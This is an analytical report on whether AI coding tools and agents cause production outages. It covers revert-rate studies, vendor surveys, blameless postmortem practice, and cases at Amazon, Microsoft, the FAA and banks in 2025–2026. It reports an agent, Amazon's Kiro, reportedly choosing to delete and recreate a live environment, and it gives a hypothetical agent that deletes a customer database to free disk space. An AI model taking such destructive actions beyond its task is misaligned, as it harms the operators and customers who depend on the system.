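Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests on GitHub for 90 days. People wrote about 3,000 of them, and five AI agents wrote the rest. The share followed by a revert was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 10.5% for Claude Code, 11.4% for Cursor, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin. Only the rates for Codex and Devin differed from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain.

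Pooling the agents gives a revert rate of about 7.7%, or an RR of 0.67. But Codex supplied three-quarters of the agents' changes, and without it the rate is 13%, or an RR of 1.13. So even within this dataset, the RR for AI depends on which agents are included. The excess fraction for Devin would be 21% if its tasks were comparable with people's, which Kraishan doesn't assume.

To measure revert rates, Kraishan looked for later commits with revert-style messages that touched the file a pull request had changed most. In a busy file, some of those commits may have undone someone else's work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, counted reverts of individual commits and found that only 0.9% to 1.6% of human commits were reverted. Their ratios varied widely between coding agents, from 0.18 for Aider to 1.34 for OpenHands.

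Khosravani and Mockus also checked, for bug fixes made by people, who had made the previous commit to the same file. AI had written that commit much less often than its share of the project's commits would predict, with ratios of actual to expected frequency of 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. They see this as evidence against the idea that AI introduces more defects. The evidence is limited because the method leaves out every bug that an agent fixed, and in these projects agents' commits were more likely than people's to be bug fixes. If developers tend to have agents fix agents' mistakes, the ratios are too low.

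Two other comparisons favour agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used the SZZ algorithm on 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people. The agents' requests were less likely to contain a commit that introduced a bug, but the difference was negligible. SZZ often identifies the wrong commit as the source of a bug, and errors that affect both groups equally make their bug rates look more similar, so the real difference could be larger than the one they found. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found edits that could break code that depends on the changed part in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's.

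Critics of AI code often quote a higher figure. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human ones. The company has an interest in that result, and its figure counts issues found in review, not outages. Putting 1.7 into the excess fraction gives 41%, but this is the share of AI-code outages caused by AI authorship only if the same proportion of AI and human issues get past review and then take a service down. Google's figures give reason to doubt that, because reviewers there commented more on AI-written changes but engineers reverted fewer of them.

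| Source | What it counts | AI rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Issues found in review | 1.7 |
| Tran and colleagues | Failed builds | 1.3 |
| Tran and colleagues | Reverts | 0.9 |
| Kraishan | Reverts within 90 days | 0.53 (Codex) to 1.26 (Devin) |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverts | 0.18 (Aider) to 1.34 (OpenHands) |
| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | Potential breaking changes | 0.47 |

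No row in the table measures outages. Researchers also cannot calculate an AI-to-human ratio for mistakes that authors catch before committing code. Leith counted these mistakes in Claude's work but knows of no comparable figure for people, because standard measurements begin once the code is committed.

### Surveys of AI-caused outages

Several surveys ask about outages directly. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) reported that 81% of engineering leaders in one survey said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior leaders in July and August at large American and British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. Failures at these companies are likely to be noticed and hard to explain, and the sample doesn't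 represent software companies in general.

The wording is broad. One event in six months is enough to answer yes, an "incident" can be much smaller than an outage, and "linked to" could include an agent's harmful command or a chatbot's bad advice as well as AI-written code.

It's also unclear how the respondents could know. Senior leaders seldom trace faults themselves, so they would be relying on conclusions engineers drew from commit histories that often don't show AI's involvement. In the same survey, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. If diagnoses go wrong that widely, some of those behind the 81% are probably wrong too.

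Even if every answer were correct, a figure around 81% is about what one would expect if AI made no difference to how often outages happen, so it would not show that AI had made them more common. Suppose AI writes half of a company's changes and they are exactly as reliable as the rest. If the company has two incidents caused by faulty changes, there is a 75% chance that at least one of those changes was AI-written. With three incidents, the chance is 88%. If AI writes three-quarters of the changes, the chance is 94% with only two incidents.

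Other vendors have obtained similar numbers. *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, from the code-review vendor Qodo, reports on a March 2026 survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders. A quarter said their organisations had suffered a complete system outage "directly caused" by AI-generated code. New Relic reported that 82% of the leaders it surveyed had experienced a production failure tied to AI-generated code within six months. The agreement between the surveys adds little, because any survey that asks large companies whether they have had at least one such event will get a high number.

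New Relic also found that 94% of leaders rated AI-generated code above human-written code at the time of review. The two results can both be true, although New Relic called them a contradiction. If AI wrote three-quarters of the changes and had an RR of 0.9, its code would be more reliable than human code and still account for 73% of the faulty changes. A survey could provide better evidence on whether AI authorship made the difference by asking each company to list its last 20 incidents, say who or what wrote each faulty change and how the company knew, and give AI's share of all its changes over the same period.

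## What postmortems record and what they leave out

Companies could answer such a survey only from their postmortems, which include AI's role only if somebody mentions it. Whether anyone does depends on how safe engineers feel describing what they did and on which questions the postmortem template includes.

### Where blameless review came from

Google has its engineers write postmortems without blaming any person or team. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping large services running, traces the practice to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal. The people closest to an accident usually know the most about it, but they also have the most to lose by talking.

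Incident reporting in Danish aviation fell quickly once reports could be made public. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007) to reveal the contents of incident reports, and in 1998 it received half as many as in 1996. A new law in 2001 made reporting compulsory, but prosecutors could no longer use a report against the person who filed it. Reports also became confidential, and breaking that confidentiality was an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Denmark told the ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, that reporting had clearly improved after two years.

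This is good evidence that people report more when they feel protected, but it doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, because reports fell when outsiders could read them and the 2001 law changed several things at once. A software company that never punishes its engineers might still get less candid postmortems if it publishes them.

Prosecutions seem to have a similar effect. FlightGlobal points to the Netherlands, where police prosecuted three air traffic controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Schiphol airport. It cites incident reporting there afterwards as evidence that such cases make staff less willing to report. In medicine, *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) describes nurses losing faith in their employers' promises after a court convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide.

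Those promises are called "just culture", which doesn't excuse everything. According to *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, hospitals redesign the system after an honest error, coach staff who take risks, and may discipline those who consciously disregard a substantial danger. Letting a coding agent work unsupervised on a live system could count as any of the three behaviours, depending on what the company had told its engineers about the tool.

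In a 2012 essay for software engineers, John Allspaw argued against punishing engineers for outages. He later reposted the essay, which is about the online marketplace Etsy, on his blog Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He describes a cycle in which a company punishes an engineer for an outage, other engineers stop giving details, managers know less about how the work is done, and the next outage becomes more likely. Etsy instead asked engineers for a full account of what they did, what they saw happen, and what they had expected and assumed. Allspaw reasons that the action must have made sense to the engineer at the time, and that the company can't prevent a repeat until it knows why.

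Google rewards such accounts. In 2014 one of its engineers told a company-wide meeting how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. Colleagues had already given him two bonuses, and the audience, which included the founders, applauded.

An account of this kind may be the only evidence that an AI was involved. If Ana, from the subscription example, expects to get in trouble for trusting the chatbot, she can leave the chatbot out of her account, and nobody reading the commit history will notice.

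### What the templates ask for

Most companies write postmortems from a template. Google's *Example Postmortem* fills one in for a fictional search engine for Shakespeare's works, which goes down for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet. The table uses the template's main fields to describe the renewal failure, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry for the renewal failure |
|---|---|
| Summary | Customers could not buy subscriptions on 29 February 2028 |
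| Impact | 1,900 failed orders |
| Root causes | The renewal calculation produced 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist |
| Trigger | The first leap day since the line went live |
| Detection | An alert for checkout errors at 00:04 |
| Resolution | Engineers made the calculation use 28 February instead |
| Action items | Add tests for leap days; check other code that handles dates |
| Lessons learned | The alert worked; the tests had a gap; few people shop at midnight |
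| Timeline | Starts at 00:00 on 29 February |

Every entry is accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them that a chatbot introduced the fault. The template has no field for the faulty commit either. In Google's Shakespeare example, an engineer reads the code and confirms that it leaks a resource whenever someone searches for an unknown word. The action items assign one colleague to fix the leak and another to write tests, but the postmortem doesn't record when the leak entered the code or how the faulty code was written.

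Other templates have much the same gap. One from Atlassian runs from a summary and timeline through root cause analysis to lessons and corrective actions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its process Correction of Error. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* asks for a timeline that starts with the first trigger, such as a bad deployment, and an explanation of any gap longer than 10 to 15 minutes. Even a timeline this detailed starts after someone has written the code, possibly years after if the defect was latent.

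AWS looks for root causes with the "five whys", in which engineers ask why the problem happened, then why that answer was true, and so on until they have the whole chain. The result depends heavily on the judgment of whoever answers. Here are two ways to apply the method to the renewal failure.

| Question | Answers that lead to the tests | Answers that lead to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the checkout fail? | The program tried to create 29 February 2029 | The program tried to create 29 February 2029 |
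| Why did it do that? | The line changes only the year | The line changes only the year |
| Why did that line reach customers? | It passed every test | Ana pasted it from a chatbot |
| Why did that happen? | No test used a leap day | It worked for every date she tried |
| Why? | The tests always use today's date | The chatbot didn't mention leap days |

Both columns are true, but the first leads to tests with fixed dates, while the second suggests searching the codebase for the same expression, since the chatbot may have given it to other engineers too. AWS asks for a remedy for every answer in the chain, so a team that wrote only the first column could follow the method and never run that search.

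Statistics compiled from postmortems have the same gap. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes 31%. Among root causes, "software" accounted for 41.35% and "development process failure" for 20.23%. A fault in AI-written code would be counted in one of those two categories, together with faults in code that people wrote.

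Google chose these categories before coding agents existed, so it didn't deliberately leave AI out. It has since published a rewritten second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*, which covers AI's effects on running services. Adding a field to a postmortem template is easy, and Google had already added some to help with automated analysis. A useful new field would record how the faulty change was written (by hand, from a completion, from pasted chatbot output, by an agent, or unknown) and how the team knows. Teams would need to fill it in for every incident, because if they did so only when they suspected AI, the totals would mostly show how often they suspected it.

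### Whether to name the AI

Some engineers would object to that field because naming the AI in a postmortem can make the person who approved the change seem less responsible for it. flyingpenguin made a similar complaint about the sketch.dev outages. Naming the AI can also draw attention away from weaknesses that would have let anyone's mistake through. TechTarget read Amazon's December outage, described below, as a sign that even the company's own engineers hadn't always reviewed what their AI tool produced.

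Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, argues that people who blame every outage on a language model will miss specific mechanisms, such as the one behind the outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database in October 2025. The published cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to run in an unlucky order. It erased the address that other programs used to reach the database in one region. I think Hall is right, since blaming AI would not have helped Amazon's engineers work out the order in which their processes ran. But a postmortem can record both the kind of fault and its origin, including whether AI wrote the code.

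Engineers on the other side treat a tool as one of the conditions of an accident, like a confusing screen or an out-of-date manual, so listing it blames nobody. Google wants postmortems to explain why someone had incomplete or incorrect information, which would include an engineer who acted on a chatbot's wrong answer. AWS likewise tells teams whose analysis ends at "human error" to ask why the error was possible. If part of the reason is that an agent proposed the change and the engineer trusted it, an analysis that omits the agent is incomplete.

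Blameless review exists to protect people, who can be frightened into silence in a way a language model can't. Engineers who use AI may have reasons to understate or overstate its role in a failure. Some will hide that they relied on it because it looks lazy. Others may exaggerate its role to excuse themselves, especially if their employer pushed them to use it. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked whether they did. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company revised its guidelines for engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use.

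Investigators can't get Allspaw's kind of account from the model, either. A session log records an agent's actions and their results, but the agent's stated reasons are generated text and can be wrong.

The two sides disagree less when the entry is specific. "AI error" is as vague as "human error". A specific entry for the deleted database from the start of this report might read: "An engineer asked an agent to free disk space. The agent had administrator rights and deleted the customer database. Nobody had to approve the command." This names the AI, the permissions and the missing approval, and a company can act on all three. If the entry left out the agent, readers wouldn't understand why anyone would delete a customer database to save space.

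### Pressures on what companies publish

Even a candid postmortem may never be published. Google shares its postmortems as widely as it can inside the company, but publishing one is a separate decision, and more people have a say in it.

AWS's postmortem template has teams record whether the incident broke a contract or a regulatory requirement, whether penalties followed, and how much trust the company lost. Each of these entries gives a lawyer or a sales manager a reason to keep the document private. A customer suing over lost orders could cite a published admission that nobody had reviewed the AI's work. Other customers might ask how much of the product an AI wrote, which most companies would struggle to answer.

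Companies that sell AI coding tools have a further reason for caution. Amazon sells the agents it uses internally, and GeekWire pointed out that this made stories about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome there. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also sell coding tools they use themselves. These companies have some of the best data for attributing an outage to AI, because they can track which code their models wrote, but they have a commercial reason not to publicize it. Bold Software's account of the sketch.dev outages was an exception.

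Some people gain from blaming AI. Firms that sell code review and debugging tools can use stories about AI-caused failures in their marketing, and employees who dislike being told to use AI may be quick to blame it for an outage. An anonymous source can also be honest but mistaken, so a company's denial and a leak that contradicts it both need checking against the underlying records, which outsiders rarely see.

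### Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of the company's 39 regions, in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the service ran.

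Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also stressed that the event was small, saying that no customer had contacted the company about it and that storage, databases and hundreds of other services were unaffected.

The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Amazon had conceded that AI tools were involved when it told the Financial Times that their involvement was a "coincidence". In both accounts, an engineer had wider permissions than intended. The table lists the remaining points.

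| Point | Financial Times's sources | Amazon | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the outage | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Monitoring data for the service |
| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Its rebuttal doesn't address this | Kiro's session log |
| Human control | Engineers let the agent work without intervening, and needed no second approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected | The log and the permission settings |
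| A second AI-related outage | Involved Amazon Q Developer, an earlier AI tool | Did not affect AWS | The review of that incident |

In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing only where it happened. Amazon had earlier described both incidents to the Financial Times as user error. Too little is public about the second outage to say what the AI did.

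The public record doesn't show whether Kiro made the difference in December. Amazon is surely right that an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. Gizmodo accepted this but replied that an AI agent, not a person, had done it. Amazon's statement would be true even if only one engineer in 20, given the same problem and permissions, would have deleted the environment. In that case, the probability that the agent's choice made the difference would be 95%.

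The permissions were also a cause, since the agent could not have deleted anything without them, so the failure does not have to be either "user error" or "AI error". By AWS's own method, it is also odd to stop at user error without explaining why the engineer had those permissions and why the agent treated deletion as a reasonable repair. The Financial Times's sources partly explain the first point, saying that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same access. That may be fine for a tool that suggests text, but it is much riskier for one that takes actions.

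Amazon's remedies also don't establish whether the engineer or the AI agent caused the failure. The company introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. A second reviewer guards equally well against mistakes by an engineer or an agent, so adding one would make sense under either explanation.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It gave no figures, and a review template with no question about AI wouldn't produce that evidence. Amazon may have other data, such as Kiro's usage logs, that it could match against its incidents. It wrote an internal postmortem of the December outage, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never released it.

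This case fits the second of the four meanings of "AI caused the outage", in which an agent takes a harmful action on a live system. Nothing published shows that faulty AI-written code was involved, so citing the case as an example of bad AI code is a mistake. Better code review might not have helped.

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. The worst lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their account details. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment".

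The retail technology teams held their weekly operations meeting the following Tuesday. Attendance was normally optional, but Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, asked staff to come. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed among the contributing factors "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

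That is a good blameless entry because it names no engineer, treats the tool as a condition and implies a remedy. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. It credits the Financial Times with seeing both versions, while a later article in Fortune credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. Neither article gives a reason. Whoever deleted the reference may have found that the claim was wrong, or may have thought it too sensitive for a widely read document. Either way, people who relied on the final version would not have learned that AI had been on the list.

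Amazon responded that the outages were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". In the same statement, Amazon claimed, as discussed earlier, that the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let the error spread.

Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The incident fits the third sense of "caused by AI", a person acting on wrong AI advice, though the weak containment and the old wiki page were also causes. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the page directly, if it stated the advice plainly. But a reader might have noticed that the page was old, and "inferred" suggests that the tool added something that wasn't on the page. Comparing the tool's answer with the wiki page would probably settle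 whether the tool made a difference, and Amazon has both unless it has deleted them.

Amazon's denial about AI-written code is harder to assess. It covers only the first sense, and the company didn't explain how it had checked. Its tools may log the code they generate, but code pasted from an outside chatbot might not appear in those logs. Amazon also didn't define the term, so it's unclear whether an engineer's change that included a few accepted completions would count.

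The more of Amazon's code AI writes, the harder it is to accept the denial without supporting detail. Suppose that each of the other three incidents came from one faulty change, and that AI-written changes are as reliable as the rest. If AI writes a quarter of the changes, there is a 42% chance that none of the three faulty changes was AI-written. If it writes half, the chance is 12.5%, and if it writes three-quarters, 1.6%. The share of Amazon's code that AI writes isn't public, and some of the incidents may not have involved new code, so this doesn't show that the company is wrong.

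The leaked note and Amazon's denial could both be true. The note described a trend that went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg, and didn't specify which incidents the meeting would discuss. Amazon's denial was about the outages of a single week. An "AI-assisted change" could also be one that an engineer typed after asking a chatbot for advice.

The two sides also disagree about what happened next. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Roytburg, citing documents obtained by CNBC, reported that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

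Staff cuts, rather than AI-written code, could explain the incidents. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several of its engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes this too. Fewer staff could mean less careful review, which would let through more faults from people and AI alike. If the cuts coincided with the spread of AI tools, it would be hard to separate their effects even with Amazon's own incident counts.

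Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the March outages as a warning about putting generative AI into production, and cites both the internal documents and Amazon's denial. It relies on the same leaked documents and company statements as the Fortune articles, so the number of articles linking these outages to AI adds little evidence. The public record supports one incident in which an engineer followed bad AI advice, because Amazon itself described it. The record also shows that a software deployment went wrong in the six-hour outage, but outsiders have only Amazon's word on who or what wrote the code.

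## The outages of November 2026 and the search for an AI cause

Between 12 and 18 November 2026, a series of failures in the United States interrupted email, flights and bank payments, and people blamed AI before most of the investigations had finished. Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, went down on 12 November. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase's systems failed on 16 November. The National Security Agency's classified network and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay also had outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that administration officials considered the outages unconnected.

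Five prominent outages in a week could be a coincidence, depending on how common such outages are. If they happen independently and average one a week, there is a 17% chance that at least one calendar week in a year will have five or more. If they average one every two weeks, the chance is about 1%. Reporters also look harder for outages after the first big one, which raises the number reported. Even if the five outages shared a cause, it may not have been AI.

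### Microsoft's two explanations

*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the Microsoft 365 outage began at 16:20 GMT on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. The outage mainly affected Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, but also disrupted Teams, SharePoint and the Copilot assistant.

Microsoft posted an explanation on 13 November, while it was still restoring the service. In the post, reproduced in Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*, Microsoft called the failure "not related to cyber or AI / agents". It blamed a problem that occurred during an earlier "network capacity upgrade" and surfaced after a recent network change.

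Two days later, customers received a preliminary post-incident report that traced the outage to a software defect. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update to its network gateway servers, which carry users' traffic to Exchange Online. The update had passed load testing and run worldwide without trouble for more than three months.

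The two explanations may be compatible. The July update could have been part of the capacity upgrade, and the recent network change could have been a shift of Teams traffic that the report also describes. But someone who read only the first explanation would have looked for a mistake in how the network was run rather than for faulty code.

### How the July defect stopped the servers

The defect caused lock contention in an internal Windows process. A lock prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data at once by making the others wait while one part holds the lock.

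Suppose every request has to hold the same lock for a thousandth of a second. The server can then handle at most 1,000 requests a second, however many processor cores it has. If each server receives 50 requests a second per core, a server with eight cores receives 400 and can handle them all. A server with 32 cores receives 1,600, so its queue grows by 600 requests every second. The waiting requests take up memory, and also processor time if they keep checking whether the lock is free.

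These invented figures show how a more powerful machine can perform worse. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker hardware with fewer cores, where the contention was milder. This is normally sensible, because an update that overloads any machine will usually overload the weakest first.

Microsoft's final report, published on 20 November (Microsoft, 2026), lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. The preliminary report had put the lost capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. Microsoft says the three conditions together were within the normal operating range and would not have disrupted service without the defect.

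To see how that could happen, suppose there are 100 servers. Each can handle 100 units of traffic when healthy, but the defect makes it freeze at 80. Maintenance takes 14 servers out of use, and Teams adds 1,000 units of traffic.

| Conditions | Total traffic | Servers in use | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight, with Teams traffic and maintenance | 5,000 | 86 | 58 |
| Peak, with Teams traffic only | 7,000 | 100 | 70 |
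| Peak, with maintenance only | 6,000 | 86 | 70 |
| Peak, with both | 7,000 | 86 | 81 |

Only the last row crosses the freezing point. The need for peak traffic also helps explain the delay before the collapse. *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Teams traffic moved just after 8pm in New York on 11 November. Scattered servers failed over the next 15 hours, but Microsoft didn't realise it had a serious problem until about 11.30 the next morning, as American business traffic was reaching its peak.

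The failure then spread because automated systems sent each frozen server's traffic to the servers still running. In the example, the first freeze raises the load on each remaining server from 81 to 82. When 20 servers are left, the load on each is 350. At Microsoft, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the lowest point, and restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic.

The fault was months old, so a rollback didn't help, and engineers had to write an update that restored the affected part of Windows to its earlier state.

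### Who or what wrote the July update

The Straits Times, which carried Bloomberg's account of the preliminary report, explains how Microsoft tested the July update but not how its engineers wrote it. Microsoft's final report opens by describing the defect and its triggers, but that description also names no author, human or AI. The final report did disclose details missing from the preliminary one. For example, Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) notes that some delayed messages to inactive consumer mailboxes had never arrived.

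This silence is no evidence that AI wrote the update, since postmortems seldom record how anyone wrote the faulty code.

Microsoft's denial of 13 November is weak evidence against an AI cause. The company issued it two days before publishing a diagnosis, but its engineers had begun deploying the fix in the early hours of that Friday, New York time. The fix restored the old code, so they must already have known which code was at fault, and they could have looked up the change in the commit history before the company made its statement. Microsoft didn't say whether anyone had done so, or whether it had checked for AI-written code committed under an employee's name.

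It is also unclear what Microsoft was denying. "AI / agents" could mean that no agent had taken a harmful action on the network, that no AI had written the faulty code, or both. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, paraphrased the company as ruling out "cyber or AI agents", which drops the slash and so limits the denial about AI to agents.

Even if AI wrote the update, a person might have made the same mistake, and load tests on machines with few cores could have missed it just as easily.

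### The nationwide ground stop

The FAA reported in *Nationwide Ground Stop* that its technical problem began at about 3.30pm Eastern time on 13 November. Nearly all departing flights stopped for about five hours. The disruption lasted three days and affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

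The public explanation became more specific over the next two and a half weeks. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot, a crash and then the outage (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). On 14 November, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said early findings pointed to the contractor L3Harris, which had been updating old technology at a remote site (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026). The FAA said a flood of data had destabilised old equipment and disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of its 22 air route control centres.

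L3Harris (2026) issued an updated statement on 30 November. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes the company as blaming an incompatibility between two types of network router, made worse by a recent upgrade of one circuit from copper to fibre. The incompatibility set off a "flooding" of messages that overwhelmed the network. L3Harris had tested and approved the equipment over several years without finding the problem.

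Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made a device that L3Harris had installed, disputes any blame, saying the device performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail". L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer to modify its software, and HPE says it isn't that manufacturer. Both companies have an interest in who gets the blame, and outsiders would need the router settings and message logs to judge between them.

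None of these explanations involves AI. The request for a software change suggests that some manufacturer's code contributed to the failure, and only that manufacturer could trace who or what wrote it. But routers from different makers failed to work together long before language models could write code, so the fault itself is no reason to suspect AI-generated code.

### The Homeland Security Secretary's theory

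On the evening of 16 November, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that he thought AI was responsible for the outages. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. Lichtenberg reports that Mullin got the theory from a contact in the technology industry. Mullin wouldn't name the contact but said it wasn't Elon Musk.

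*DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the theory that organisations install a program that can write code, and the program starts fixing itself faster than their older systems can handle. Mullin compared this to a change order on a house, where changing one thing means changing everything else.

The theory combines two of the meanings of "AI caused it", since the program both writes faulty code and acts on a live system. An investigator could test the theory, because an agent that kept changing a running system would normally leave records of its commands and commits. Mullin mentioned no such records and didn't say which of the affected systems had an agent running on them. The FAA, Microsoft and Chase had each given their own explanation, and none blamed AI.

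In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98% certain that the country wasn't under cyberattack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated". AI could in principle still have caused separate faults at separate organisations, but showing this would take separate evidence for each one.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of AI, told Fortune that he had the same intuition as Mullin's contact. He doubted that the companies were being fully candid, or that anyone had fully investigated the incidents. Marcus is right to be wary given Amazon's narrow denials earlier in the year, but doubts about a company's explanation don't make AI the most likely alternative. He also suggested that outsiders might be able to investigate using public logs. These can show when a service failed, but the commits and agent sessions that would identify the code's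 author are usually private.

The claim became more alarming as it spread. Mullin had relayed a guess about clumsy software and played down the idea of an attack, but Fortune ran Lichtenberg's article under a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI".

### Hurried patches at the banks and the NSA

A different claim about AI, with better support, emerged on 18 November. Stanciuc describes a report in The Washington Sun, based on three unnamed people, about what Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress. The executives and the agency reportedly said that AI models had found many security flaws in their systems, and that the rush to fix them had caused the outages by temporarily overwhelming those systems. The organisations felt they had to hurry because attackers have similar AI tools.

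A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, made the narrower claim that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages" (Forlini, 2026, *AI is driving a wave of system patches*). This may not be independent confirmation, because Warner's office could have been relying on the same private conversations.

Organisations have far more to patch. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the recent outages to "a deluge of patches".

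More patches would cause more outages even if nobody rushed. If each fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, a team that installs 170 fixes a month will have such a failure about once every six months. At 1,400 fixes a month, it will have 1.4 failures a month. If haste doubles the risk of each fix, the figure rises to 2.8. In this example, nearly half of the increase comes from the number of fixes alone, so restoring the old testing time would still leave the team with many more failures than before.

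In December 2025, an urgent security fix caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic. The company was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, when one of its changes triggered an error that had been in its own code for years. About 28% of its web traffic failed for some 25 minutes. The incident shows that hurried patching can cause an outage, but not what happened at the NSA or the banks a year later.

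The broad claim that AI-driven patching caused all of the week's outages doesn't fit what the operators have published. Microsoft's faulty update was three months old and had been through load testing, and L3Harris traced the ground stop to routers. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from the fact-checking site Crosscheck, rated The Washington Sun's central claim misleading and the broad claim unproven. It also pointed out that the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the broad claim.

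The contradiction is less clear for JPMorgan. A Chase spokesperson blamed a software bug in systems on the bank's own premises, while an FBI official pointed to a software release that Chase rolled out earlier that Monday. Either a faulty security patch or a faulty new feature would match both descriptions. The bank could settle this by saying what was in the release and, if it contained a security fix, how the bank learned of the flaw.

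The number of separate bank failures is also uncertain. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank reported delays on transactions involving Chase, so some of the outages reported at other banks may have been effects of the Chase outage.

The strongest statement came on 24 November from a named source. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, tied recent banking glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching. Moynihan can find out what happened to his own bank's systems and has little to gain from admitting that its patches caused trouble, but he is a less direct witness to events at other banks. "AI patching" is also ambiguous, since it could mean fixing flaws that AI has found or having AI write the fixes.

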